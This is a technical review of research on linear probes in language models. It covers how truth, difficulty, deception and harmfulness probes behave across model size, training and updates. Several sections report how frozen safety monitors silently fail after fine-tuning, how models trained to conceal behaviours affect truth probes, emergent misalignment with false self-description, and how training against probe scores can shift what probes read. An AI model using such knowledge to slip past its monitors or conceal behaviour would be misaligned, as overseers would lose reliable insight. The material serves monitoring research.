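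Adding an instruction to a prompt can change the truth direction even when the statement stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by a request to judge whether they are correct. For simple factual recall, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. On several factual tasks, the probes trained on bare statements also did much worse when the request was added.

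The score can also change with position in a conversation. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single statements work well on short chats that end in a lie, but less well when the lie comes earlier. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes cases where a model represents a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes mainly affected claims the conversation was about, and the representation of unrelated general facts mostly stayed the same. Steering with the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. A developer who trained on a probe's score over long conversations might therefore reward different things at the beginning and the end.

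Some changes of wording lower the score only slightly on average. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its last message. The researchers trained three versions, which asked whether the model had lied, whether it had been honest and whether its answer had been truthful. Their median balanced accuracies across models were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. But the best question varied from model to model. The two alternatives did better than the question about lying on Qwen 3.5 4B and worse on DeepSeek-V3.2. This is the interaction between model and wording that generalizability theory measures, and it means a question that works well on one model may not be the best choice for another.

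## Signal and output across model sizes and stages of training

When researchers fit a new probe to every model or checkpoint, a low score can't come from an outdated probe. They can then check whether the probe's score and the model's performance rise and fall together.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict how hard a maths problem is from a model's activations just after it had read the problem. Difficulty was based on how often students solved each problem in the AMC set, taken from school competitions, and on how often language models did in GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. They tried every layer and several token positions in about 60 models, all descended from Qwen or Llama, and kept the best probe for each model. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted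 order of difficulty with the actual order and equals 1 if they match.

The best probe reached 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for model-derived difficulty. To measure the effect of size, they fitted

1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

where ρ is the probe's correlation, N the number of parameters and C a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for the AMC problems and 0.020 for GSM8K. With α = 0.045, a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap, which would raise a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.865. Even this small gain is uneven. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, the correlation was 0.851 at 1.5B parameters, 0.850 at 32B and 0.880 at 72B. Larger models also tend to have more layers to choose from, which slightly favours them when only the best probe counts.

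The two sets differ in their problems as well as their labels, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 can't be attributed to the labels alone. A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), fixed this by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. This time, model difficulty was the tested model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The table gives Spearman correlations and includes a classifier given only the problem's words for comparison.

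| What the probe or classifier predicts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

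The probe for human difficulty correlates more strongly with its target than the probe for the model's own success does, but much of human difficulty is already visible in a question's wording. Human difficulty is also the same for every model, whereas a model's success rate depends on the model and on how long it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probe for the model's own success predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did.

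Part of the decline from 0.58 to 0.40 may come from the labels. GPT-OSS made only five attempts at each problem, and if it solved most problems every time, those problems would have the same label and could not be ranked against each other.

### Opposite trends during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell next trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on 8,890 maths problems, rewarding correct answers. They saved the model after every step and fitted new probes to each saved version. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The probe for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while the one for model-derived difficulty lost up to half its score in the early and middle layers.

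Two quantities that both change during training will be correlated even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore removed the straight-line trend over training from each probe's score and from accuracy, then compared what was left. The slope of accuracy against the probe's score was +6.66 for human difficulty and −0.63 for model-derived difficulty. Accuracy tended to be above its trend when the human-difficulty probe scored above its own, and below it when the model-derived probe did.

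The signs of the slopes are more informative than their sizes, because a slope is steep whenever the probe's score barely changes. But even the signs come from a single training run. Accuracy peaked well before the end of that run, so a straight line fits it poorly and leaves a curve. Anything else that rose early and levelled off would correlate with that curve.

The two "difficulty" signals may go in opposite directions because their labels measure different things. The GSM8K labels record which problems other language models had failed. As a model learns to solve those problems, the labels become a worse guide to what it finds hard, and training doesn't reward it for keeping track of them. The other labels record how hard students found each problem, which doesn't change as the model improves. Lugoloobi and Russell give a similar explanation, although they didn't track the model's own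 current success rate, the signal that would test it best.

A developer training on a "difficulty" score would have to decide whose difficulty it should measure. The score that is easiest to read and most stable may also be the least informative about the particular model being trained.

### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Difficulty is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to say when a model has the information and fails to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used facts with a definite answer. Their prompts list several name-task pairs, add distracting text, then ask which task belongs to one of the names. They draw new pairs each time, so the model has to rely on the prompt. With six pairs, picking one of the listed tasks at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

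One study tested Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining (the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text). In one analysis of the 1.4B model, probe accuracy at the end of the question rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's accuracy reached only 61.0%. The gap between the two widened as training went on. At the last checkpoint, the probe identified the right task in 95.3% of the cases that the model got wrong.

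A probe can find the right answer in a model's activations when the model answers wrongly, even if no information about the answer is lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small example. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model picks the option with the higher score, so it always answers A. A probe could find the right answer in its activations, but anyone could also work it out from the two output scores.

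To test for a real loss, they trained one classifier on the last activation and another on the output scores for the 25 possible tasks, then tried both on prompts with new wording. On the final 1.4B checkpoint's errors, the activation classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the output-score classifier 18.1%, and there was no detectable difference in how well they predicted the answer. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because neither did much better than picking a listed task at random. It does show that the 95.3% may not hold for other prompts, layers and training sets.

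Steering gives some evidence that the probe's directions can affect the answer. On the final checkpoint, pushing the activations from the model's answer towards the probe's answer raised accuracy over all questions from 32.3% to 75.3%. At an early checkpoint, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. But steering at that early checkpoint corrected 239 of 298 errors when the researchers supplied the right answer as the target, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. So steering could already work at that stage, and the later improvement may have come from the probe choosing better targets, although the saved data don't allow a direct check.

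### Values that the model has to compute

In all these tests, the answer was written in the prompt. Safety-relevant properties, such as an intention to deceive, usually aren't stated there, so it matters whether the method also works when the model has to infer the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried it on several such tasks and mostly could not show that it worked.

One problem was that the right value often appeared in the prompt. On real Python programs, probes for a variable's final value did about three times as well as guessing from all possible values, but no better than picking one of the values in the prompt. In a task where objects were moved between boxes, probes recovered an object's starting location 54% to 87% of the time, but its final location at most 29% of the time.

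Another problem was that the models made too few mistakes in a test on predicting the output of code. They made only 7 to 12, and the researchers had decided in advance that they needed at least 40, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

The exception was a task in which six models had to follow a variable through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, probes found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as picking a value from the prompt would. But the probes never did better than the model's own output scores, in which the right value often ranked second, so a developer could get that information without a probe.

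### Frozen and refitted probes

Later training can bring the probe and the output closer together. Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on example responses cut its errors on the pairing task from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised the accuracy of refitted probes from 78.7% to 95.3%. Further training on preferences and rewards changed little.

Reinforcement learning on code went less well. In a version of Olmo-3-7B trained this way for 2,400 steps, accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59.0% to 51.0%. Probe accuracy fell too:

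| Probe | At the start | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Refitting the probe recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 drop, so about half of the drop came from the frozen probe being out of date. The other half remained after refitting, which could mean that the model held less information about the pairs or held the same information in a form that a linear probe reads less well. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show how the activations moved to make the old probe fail.

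The refitted probe's decline is uncertain, because the same paper reports a probe on held-out examples that showed no trend over this run. The reward was for code, so nothing in the training targeted the probe's score.

### A gap that closes during pretraining

The widening gap in Pythia is not a general rule. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed a gap that nearly closed in OLMo 3 32B. Introspection here means that a model can report something about its own activations. Their test has four steps:

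1. Give the model nine numbered sentences and tell it that its processing of one or more of them may be altered.
2. Add a vector to the activations of one sentence, leaving the text as it is.
3. Ask the model which sentence was altered, and take the number to which it gives the highest score.
4. Train a probe to answer the same question from the activation at the point where the model is about to answer.

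The table shows accuracy when the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Chance is 11.1%.

| Stage of training and layer altered | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The probe's accuracy hardly changed between the first two rows, while the model's own accuracy rose from chance to about 90%, so a developer who watched only the probe would have missed the improvement.

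Some of the early gap arises because each probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. The researchers also chose the main setting after seeing the results, and the released model answered best in that setting. With the vector added at layer 6, much of the gap remained at the end of training.

The probe could read the location even in the untrained network, where it scored 37.2%, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A large disturbance leaves traces in later activations because of how the network passes information along, even when its weights are random. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that identifies the altered sentence may be using an easily available trace, so success need not mean it has wider access to its own workings.

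One reason signal and output differ early in training is that the model hasn't yet learned to turn its activations into words. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a table of weights, with one row for each token, and the model has to learn this table too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At an early checkpoint, Pythia-1B ranks "is" above "are", but "are" ranks higher when the same activation is multiplied by the finished model's table.

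In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. To test whether the table's slow learning contributes to such gaps, He and colleagues trained small models that differed in how fast the table learned. The gap between probe and output closed sooner when the table learned faster, and the models ended up about equally good. The models had only 31 million parameters, and the researchers trained each one once, but the result suggests that an early gap may reflect unfinished training more than a model withholding information.

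### Harmful behaviour and self-assessment

A model's outputs can also be inconsistent with each other. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data often start to behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) asked whether such models also describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each of six datasets and tested each model on 350 questions.

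The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 87% to 93% of questions. When asked whether they resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one, they chose the misaligned one 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave at least one harmful answer on 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively, but always chose the aligned description. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

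The researchers then built two difference-of-means directions in each Qwen model. One separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the other separated answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned from answers in which it rated itself as aligned. The two directions were almost at right angles in all six models. Probes for harmful behaviour didn't reliably predict self-assessment, or vice versa.

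Weckauff and colleagues suggest that separate encoding explains how a model can be harmful and still call itself aligned. Separate encoding may make this possible, but it can't explain why only three of the models behaved this way, because the directions were just as separate in the other three. The two sets of activations also came from very different tasks, answering questions about dangerous or sensitive topics and giving self-ratings, so directions built from them might have little in common whatever the model represents.

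Probes of each kind transferred well between models. Harm probes trained on any one of the six models beat chance on each of the other five, which makes 30 out of 30 pairings. The self-assessment probes did even better. But all six models came from the same original, so they probably share some structure. The probes also read activations averaged over the model's whole answer, so a self-assessment probe could be detecting the words of the rating.

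The practical danger in training is choosing the wrong one of these signals. The security-advice model already describes itself as aligned, so rewarding low self-assessed misalignment would do little to reduce its harmful answers.

### Size trends across model families

Two trends with model size have support from several model families. The first concerns what a question adds to the activations. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from seven families, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, on simple spelling facts, such as the last letter of "cat". It compared a prompt that asks for the last letter with one that only mentions the word.

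A probe could read a word's last letter from the word's own tokens in every model, whether or not the prompt asked for it, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve with model size. Asking for the letter made it easier to read at the point where the model answers. This effect grew with size, including within model families, but only in the later layers. The gap between the probe and the model's answers showed no clear trend with size once Acharya and colleagues accounted for probes that were already close to perfect.

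The second trend is a narrowing gap between signal and output. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 models from eight families on mythology. A probe read sentences such as one saying that Zeus is the supreme sky god, and predicted which of ten cultures the name came from. The models then had to name the god from its culture and role. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each of the five families with a clear order of sizes.

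| Family | Parameters | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.2B to 8B | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B to 31B | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.95 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Phi 4 | 3.8B to 14B | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.52 to 0.86 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B to 7B | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B to 34B | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.26 |

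The gap between the probe and the free answer shrank in all five families but never closed, and Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent cultural knowledge that they fail to express. But the probe's sentence already contained the name, and recognising that Zeus is Greek is easier than recalling his name from a description. In the multiple-choice version, where the model picks from ten names, the gap disappeared in the largest Phi and Yi models, and the largest Gemma model did much better than its probe. How much unexpressed knowledge a model appears to have therefore depends heavily on the question format.

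The other trends have narrower support. The trend for human difficulty comes from the Qwen and Llama lines, and is small and uneven. On the pairing task, probes became reliable only in Pythia models of 1B parameters or more. Results from OLMo-2 are consistent with this at two of three sizes, but the code that produced them is missing, so nobody can check how the researchers chose the layers. The introspection study covers two sizes of one model family. Claims that evaluation awareness grows with model size depend on the prompt wording and the choice of models.

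A size trend can also come from the probe's training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that the robustness of standard deception probes rose from 0.652 at 1B parameters to 0.759 at 4B, then fell to 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. When the researchers trained the probes on examples in more varied styles, the 27B probe recovered as well as the 4B one, so the drop may not mean that deception is harder to read in larger models. Even these probes responded to prompts that call for deception whether or not the model then deceived, so the trend may have little to do with the model's behaviour.

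## Whether a fixed probe still works after the model is updated

Refitting a probe at every checkpoint requires fresh activations and labelled examples, so developers would prefer to build a probe once and keep using it. But a frozen probe can go out of date without producing an error. As long as the updated model's activations have the same number of entries, the old weights still produce a score, even if that score no longer tracks what the probe was trained to detect.

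### Which updates spoil a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests frozen probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe reads the last token of a prompt to detect one of four properties: harmful content, personal information, high stakes, or real danger in a request that sounds dangerous. The probe for real danger is called a refusal probe because it separates requests a model should refuse from ones it shouldn't.

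Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Three fine-tuned the model on general instructions, safety data or privacy data using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Three more merged those extra weights into the model, and one, QLoRA, applied safety fine-tuning to a quantized model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations.

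| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The designers of quantization methods try to keep the model's outputs the same, and this seems to keep the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. The contrast is large, but the 2,520 results are far from independent. Merging the extra weights hardly changes what the model computes, so merged and unmerged versions failed in almost exactly the same places, and each model effectively had only four fine-tuning runs. When Duan repeated the safety run with three random seeds, the median loss varied by up to 0.024, which is large compared with a typical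 loss of 0.037.

The property a probe detects affected how well it held up as much as the type of update did. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations for privacy probes, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include quantization, which did little damage to any probe. For fine-tuning alone, privacy probes lost that much in at least 82% of combinations, calculated from Duan's counts.

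Training a behaviour doesn't necessarily stop its probe from working, since most of the refusal probes still worked after safety fine-tuning. Privacy fine-tuning probably contributed to the privacy probes' failures, but their AUROC also fell by 0.13 or more under safety fine-tuning. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature, stored along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. The privacy probes also started with the lowest median AUROC (0.848, against 0.993 for refusal), so a smaller drop may have been enough to make them fail.

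All four properties belong to the prompt, so the right answer stays the same however much the model changes. The test therefore isolates whether the probe can still read the activations, but it doesn't show whether a probe for the model's own behaviour would stay accurate as that behaviour changed. In a small check with 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

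Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update, such as its type and the probe's original AUROC. For a type of update missing from its training data, the predictor's ranking of probes correlated at 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model missing from its training data, it did little better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). A developer could use the predictor to decide which probes to check first, but would still have to check them.

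### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail after an update because of drift, where the information moves elsewhere in the activations, or erasure, where the activations no longer contain it. Suppose a model's activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, the second is unrelated to harmfulness, and the probe has weights w = (1, 0). If an update causes drift by swapping the two numbers, the probe's output depends only on the unrelated number and its AUROC drops to 0.5, but a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) is perfect. If the update instead causes erasure by setting the first number to 0 for every prompt, no probe on these activations can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

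Refitting a probe distinguishes information that has moved from information that has been lost. Duan refitted probes in 42 combinations and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to 0.898. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly moved the information. However, refitting recovered only about half of the loss in the run of reinforcement learning on code described earlier.

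Refitting needs labels, but Duan could also repair probes without them, using a method called realignment:

1. Collect prompts without labels and run each one through both the old model and the new one.
2. Save the two activations for each prompt, taken from the same layer.
3. Find a matrix M and a constant vector c for which M·h + c, calculated from the new activation h, comes as close as possible to the old activation.
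4. For each new input, apply this map first and then the frozen probe, so that the score is w·(M·h + c) + b.

In the example above, M would swap the two numbers back. The method needs no labels because the old probe has already learned from them, and M only has to translate between the two models. Realignment can correct drift but not erasure, because the final score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. If no linear probe works on the new activations, realignment won't work either.

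In a separate test of 216 combinations, realignment repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was low, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70, but the results were much better than that. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, the probes got worse, so the gains depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

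*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found faster drift in small models trained on made-up stories. After 1,500 further training steps, frozen probes performed close to chance in all three runs. The probes also failed when moved between models that differed only in their random seed. A map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the probes in all nine cases.

Dingeto also found that a map that only rotates the activations, without stretching them, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery required a map that could also stretch or mix the activations along 16 to 64 directions. A developer who allows only rotations may therefore conclude that the signal has been erased when it has only drifted.

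In the same paper, training did erase information from a model. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text, then rebuilds them from that description. Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions. These lacked some of the original detail, so training removed that detail from the model, and even refitted probes lost accuracy. The model predicted text as well as before, so the loss did not show in its ordinary performance.

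### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Duan judged probes mainly by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts reached it. They then froze both the probe and the threshold, replaced the model with a later public version, and counted again how many benign prompts reached the threshold. The table gives five of their 18 results.

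| Update | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | False-positive rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 0.917 to 0.911 | 40% to 79% | 17.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 0.920 to 0.921 | 41% to 68% | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 to 0.916 | 42% to 57% | 3.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of chat training | 0.986 to 0.986 | 83% to 84% | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B chat version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 74% to 37% | 0.055 |

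In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios over many random splits of the data.) The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 results, none of which would count as a failure by Duan's criteria.

An update can raise the false-positive rate without changing the AUROC if it raises every score by the same amount. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score, benign and harmful, by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new benign average, and about 9% of benign prompts reach it. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the prompts has not changed. A rise of 1.3 standard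 deviations would be enough to produce the 15% false-positive rate in Mistral.

If the update also increases the spread of the benign scores by 50%, the 9% false-positive rate becomes about 19%. Shire and Kim tested how far changes in the average and the spread explain the new false-positive rates. Estimates using both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73.0% for estimates using the average alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved appreciably, the figures were 77% and 41%.

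The probe's false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of Shire and Kim's first nine results, which mostly compare a base model (one trained only to predict text) with its chat version. In the other nine, which mostly compare one chat model with a later one, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. This doesn't establish that updates between chat models are safer, because the probe read bare prompts in the first group and usually read them in the model's chat format in the second. When the probe read the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, three results in the second group changed category. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

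A developer can check the threshold without new labels by reusing the benign prompts that were used to set it. The developer runs them through the new model and counts how many reach the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had changed by a factor of two or more, and correctly found no such change in 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's criteria detected 2% of the cases with such a change.

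The developer repairs the threshold by moving it to the score that 1% of the stored prompts now reach. In the first nine results, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair doesn't necessarily restore detection. In Mistral, the probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts need to resemble those the probe will be used on.

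### Why a realigned probe may still need a new threshold

Shire and Kim also tried realignment, keeping the old threshold. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried both ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix, and a pure rotation. They applied each method to their 18 results and to nine models they had fine-tuned themselves. AUROC remained acceptable in every case, but the false-positive rate was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with rotation.

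This is consistent with Duan's result, because Duan's probes had lost AUROC that realignment could restore, whereas Shire and Kim's had lost almost none. Shire and Kim's test depended on mapping the highest-scoring 1% of benign prompts accurately, and a map that fits most prompts closely can still misplace those few. Ridge regression also tends to pull its estimates towards the average, especially when it has only 1,000 prompts to fit activations with thousands of dimensions, and this could narrow the spread of the scores. After realigning a probe, developers should therefore remeasure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

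The two studies disagree more about how much AUROC probes lose after fine-tuning. The median loss was 0.037 in Duan's LoRA runs and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. The cause is unclear because the studies used different models, data and tasks. Probe position may contribute, since Duan read a single token and Shire and Kim averaged over many. When Shire and Kim read only the last token, one result changed from a gain in AUROC to a loss of 0.048, although they also chose the layer again for that test.

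### Probes for what a model believes

An update can also change the property that a probe is supposed to measure. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that present invented companies and people as real. They either trained the chat model directly or trained the base model and added the weight changes to the chat model (grafting). In a second round of training, they taught the models to conceal a behaviour that the documents had also instilled.

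They fitted truth probes to the unmodified models using unrelated facts, then used the frozen probes to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional or made-up ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Unmodified | Direct training | Grafting | Direct training, then concealment | Grafting, then concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
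| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The second round of training brought the Qwen probes partly back, so a frozen probe doesn't necessarily get steadily worse as training continues.

Drift may explain only part of the drop in Qwen. When asked whether things were real, the unmodified model gave real things a probability 87 percentage points higher than made-up ones, but after direct training the gap was 31 points. The model itself had become worse at telling them apart, and the probe may have correctly detected this.

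In Llama, the same gap shrank from 78 points to 23, but the frozen probe's AUROC hardly changed. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a model can rank real things above made-up ones even when the gap is small. Still, a developer who looked only at the AUROC would have missed a large change in the model's outputs. High accuracy about the world after an update is not enough to show that a probe still tracks the model's beliefs.

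### Probes carried forward through pretraining

Some probes last much longer. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict which benchmark questions a model would answer correctly. Their best probe is a small neural network that reads the activations at every layer. They fitted it to OLMo-3-7B after 200,000 steps of pretraining and applied it unchanged to later checkpoints. Its AUROC was 0.764 at the start and 0.751 at the last checkpoint. A probe fitted at step 1,400,000 reached 0.778 on that last checkpoint, so the old probe was only slightly less accurate than a newer one. On Apertus-8B, an early probe's AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.743.

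The score of a second probe design, which works through small changes to the model's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period in OLMo. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to later changes in the weights that the probe modifies. Ordinary linear probes averaged only 0.581 even on the checkpoint they were trained on, so we can't tell from this study how well a good linear probe would last.

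The best probe may have kept working partly because hard questions tend to stay hard. A probe that ranks questions by difficulty could do well on later checkpoints without detecting much about how the model had changed. Liu and colleagues' test with damaged models fits this explanation. They added random noise to one checkpoint's weights, which cut its average success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The probe's prediction fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, and its AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.760. As with the harmfulness probes, it still ranked questions almost as well as before but greatly overestimated the success rate.

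### Training the model to stay readable

Instead of repairing the probe, Dingeto tried to keep the model readable. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors that read one layer and learn together with the model. Training minimises

loss = text-prediction loss + weight × predictors' loss

and the gradient of the second term runs back into the model, so the model learns to keep the chosen information in linear form. The predictors' targets come from outside the model. In the main experiment, on Pythia-160M, they were whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens.

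The model could have learned to encode the information in a way that only the predictors could read, so Dingeto tested readability with fresh probes. These reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without the predictors. Training with the predictors raised the text-prediction loss by 0.010 nats per token, which is too small to distinguish from zero and equals an increase of about 1% in perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token). With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or roughly 15% to 22% in perplexity.

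The fresh probes also showed that an early version with 512 words had not made the model more readable. The predictors had achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is usually true. Dingeto fixed this by giving rare words more weight in the loss.

Readability fell quickly after the predictors were removed. During ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC of probes for half of the chosen words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the 0.770 of the model that never had the predictors. Dingeto refitted the probes each time, so drift can't explain the drop. Applying the predictors' loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.849.

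RECAP requires knowing the right answer for every training example. The answer is easy to get when the probe reads words in a text, but much harder when it reads whether a model is lying. Keeping information readable also doesn't make the model use it. When Dingeto replaced activations at the layer the predictors read, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Reading a target at every training step

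Training on a probe's score slightly changes the model at every step, and the probe's readings can quickly become inaccurate. After Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data for 25 steps, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 10 on average across layers. After 25 steps on general instructions, the factor was 1.6. Training for longer didn't make the error worse. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

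Almost all of the change in the activations was at right angles to the probe's direction. At one layer, safety training moved the average benign activation by 51 units (standard deviations of the activation's individual numbers), with about 2 units along the probe's direction. General training moved it by 29 units, with less than 0.1 along that direction. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. If so, probes used in safety training may need checking more often than other probes.

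How much a change in the probe's scores matters depends on how training uses them. If a developer penalises every response above a fixed threshold, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 15% means wrongly penalising 15 times as many responses. If training only compares responses from the same checkpoint, a uniform shift does no harm, because scores of 1 and 2 that become 2 and 3 keep the same order and difference. A drop in AUROC would make these comparisons less accurate, and resetting the threshold wouldn't fix that. If the spread of the scores doubles, differences in reward also double unless the developer rescales the scores.

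The repairs are also harder to apply during training. Duan could refit probes using the old labels because the labels described prompts. Labels for the model's own conduct go out of date as its responses change, so someone has to label the new responses. Realignment needs no labels, but it fits a map that makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's. If training has changed how the model represents the prompts used to fit the map, the map may partly reverse that change, so that the probe's score describes the old model. Fitting the map to prompts unrelated to the target behaviour should reduce this risk.

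Developers can avoid drift by running the responses through the original model and reading its activations, but the score then reflects how the original model represents a response, not what happened inside the model that wrote it. If they instead read activations from the model being trained, they need to decide how often to check that the probe still works. An interval short enough for ordinary fine-tuning may be too long when the loss includes the probe's score, because training can then lower the loss directly by changing the activations the probe reads.

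## Training a model directly against its probe scores

Early work avoided drift because it never changed the model it probed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) aimed to make language models less inclined to agree with users just to please them. It put the probe in the reward model instead of the language model. Reward models often favour sycophantic responses, perhaps because the people who compare responses tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

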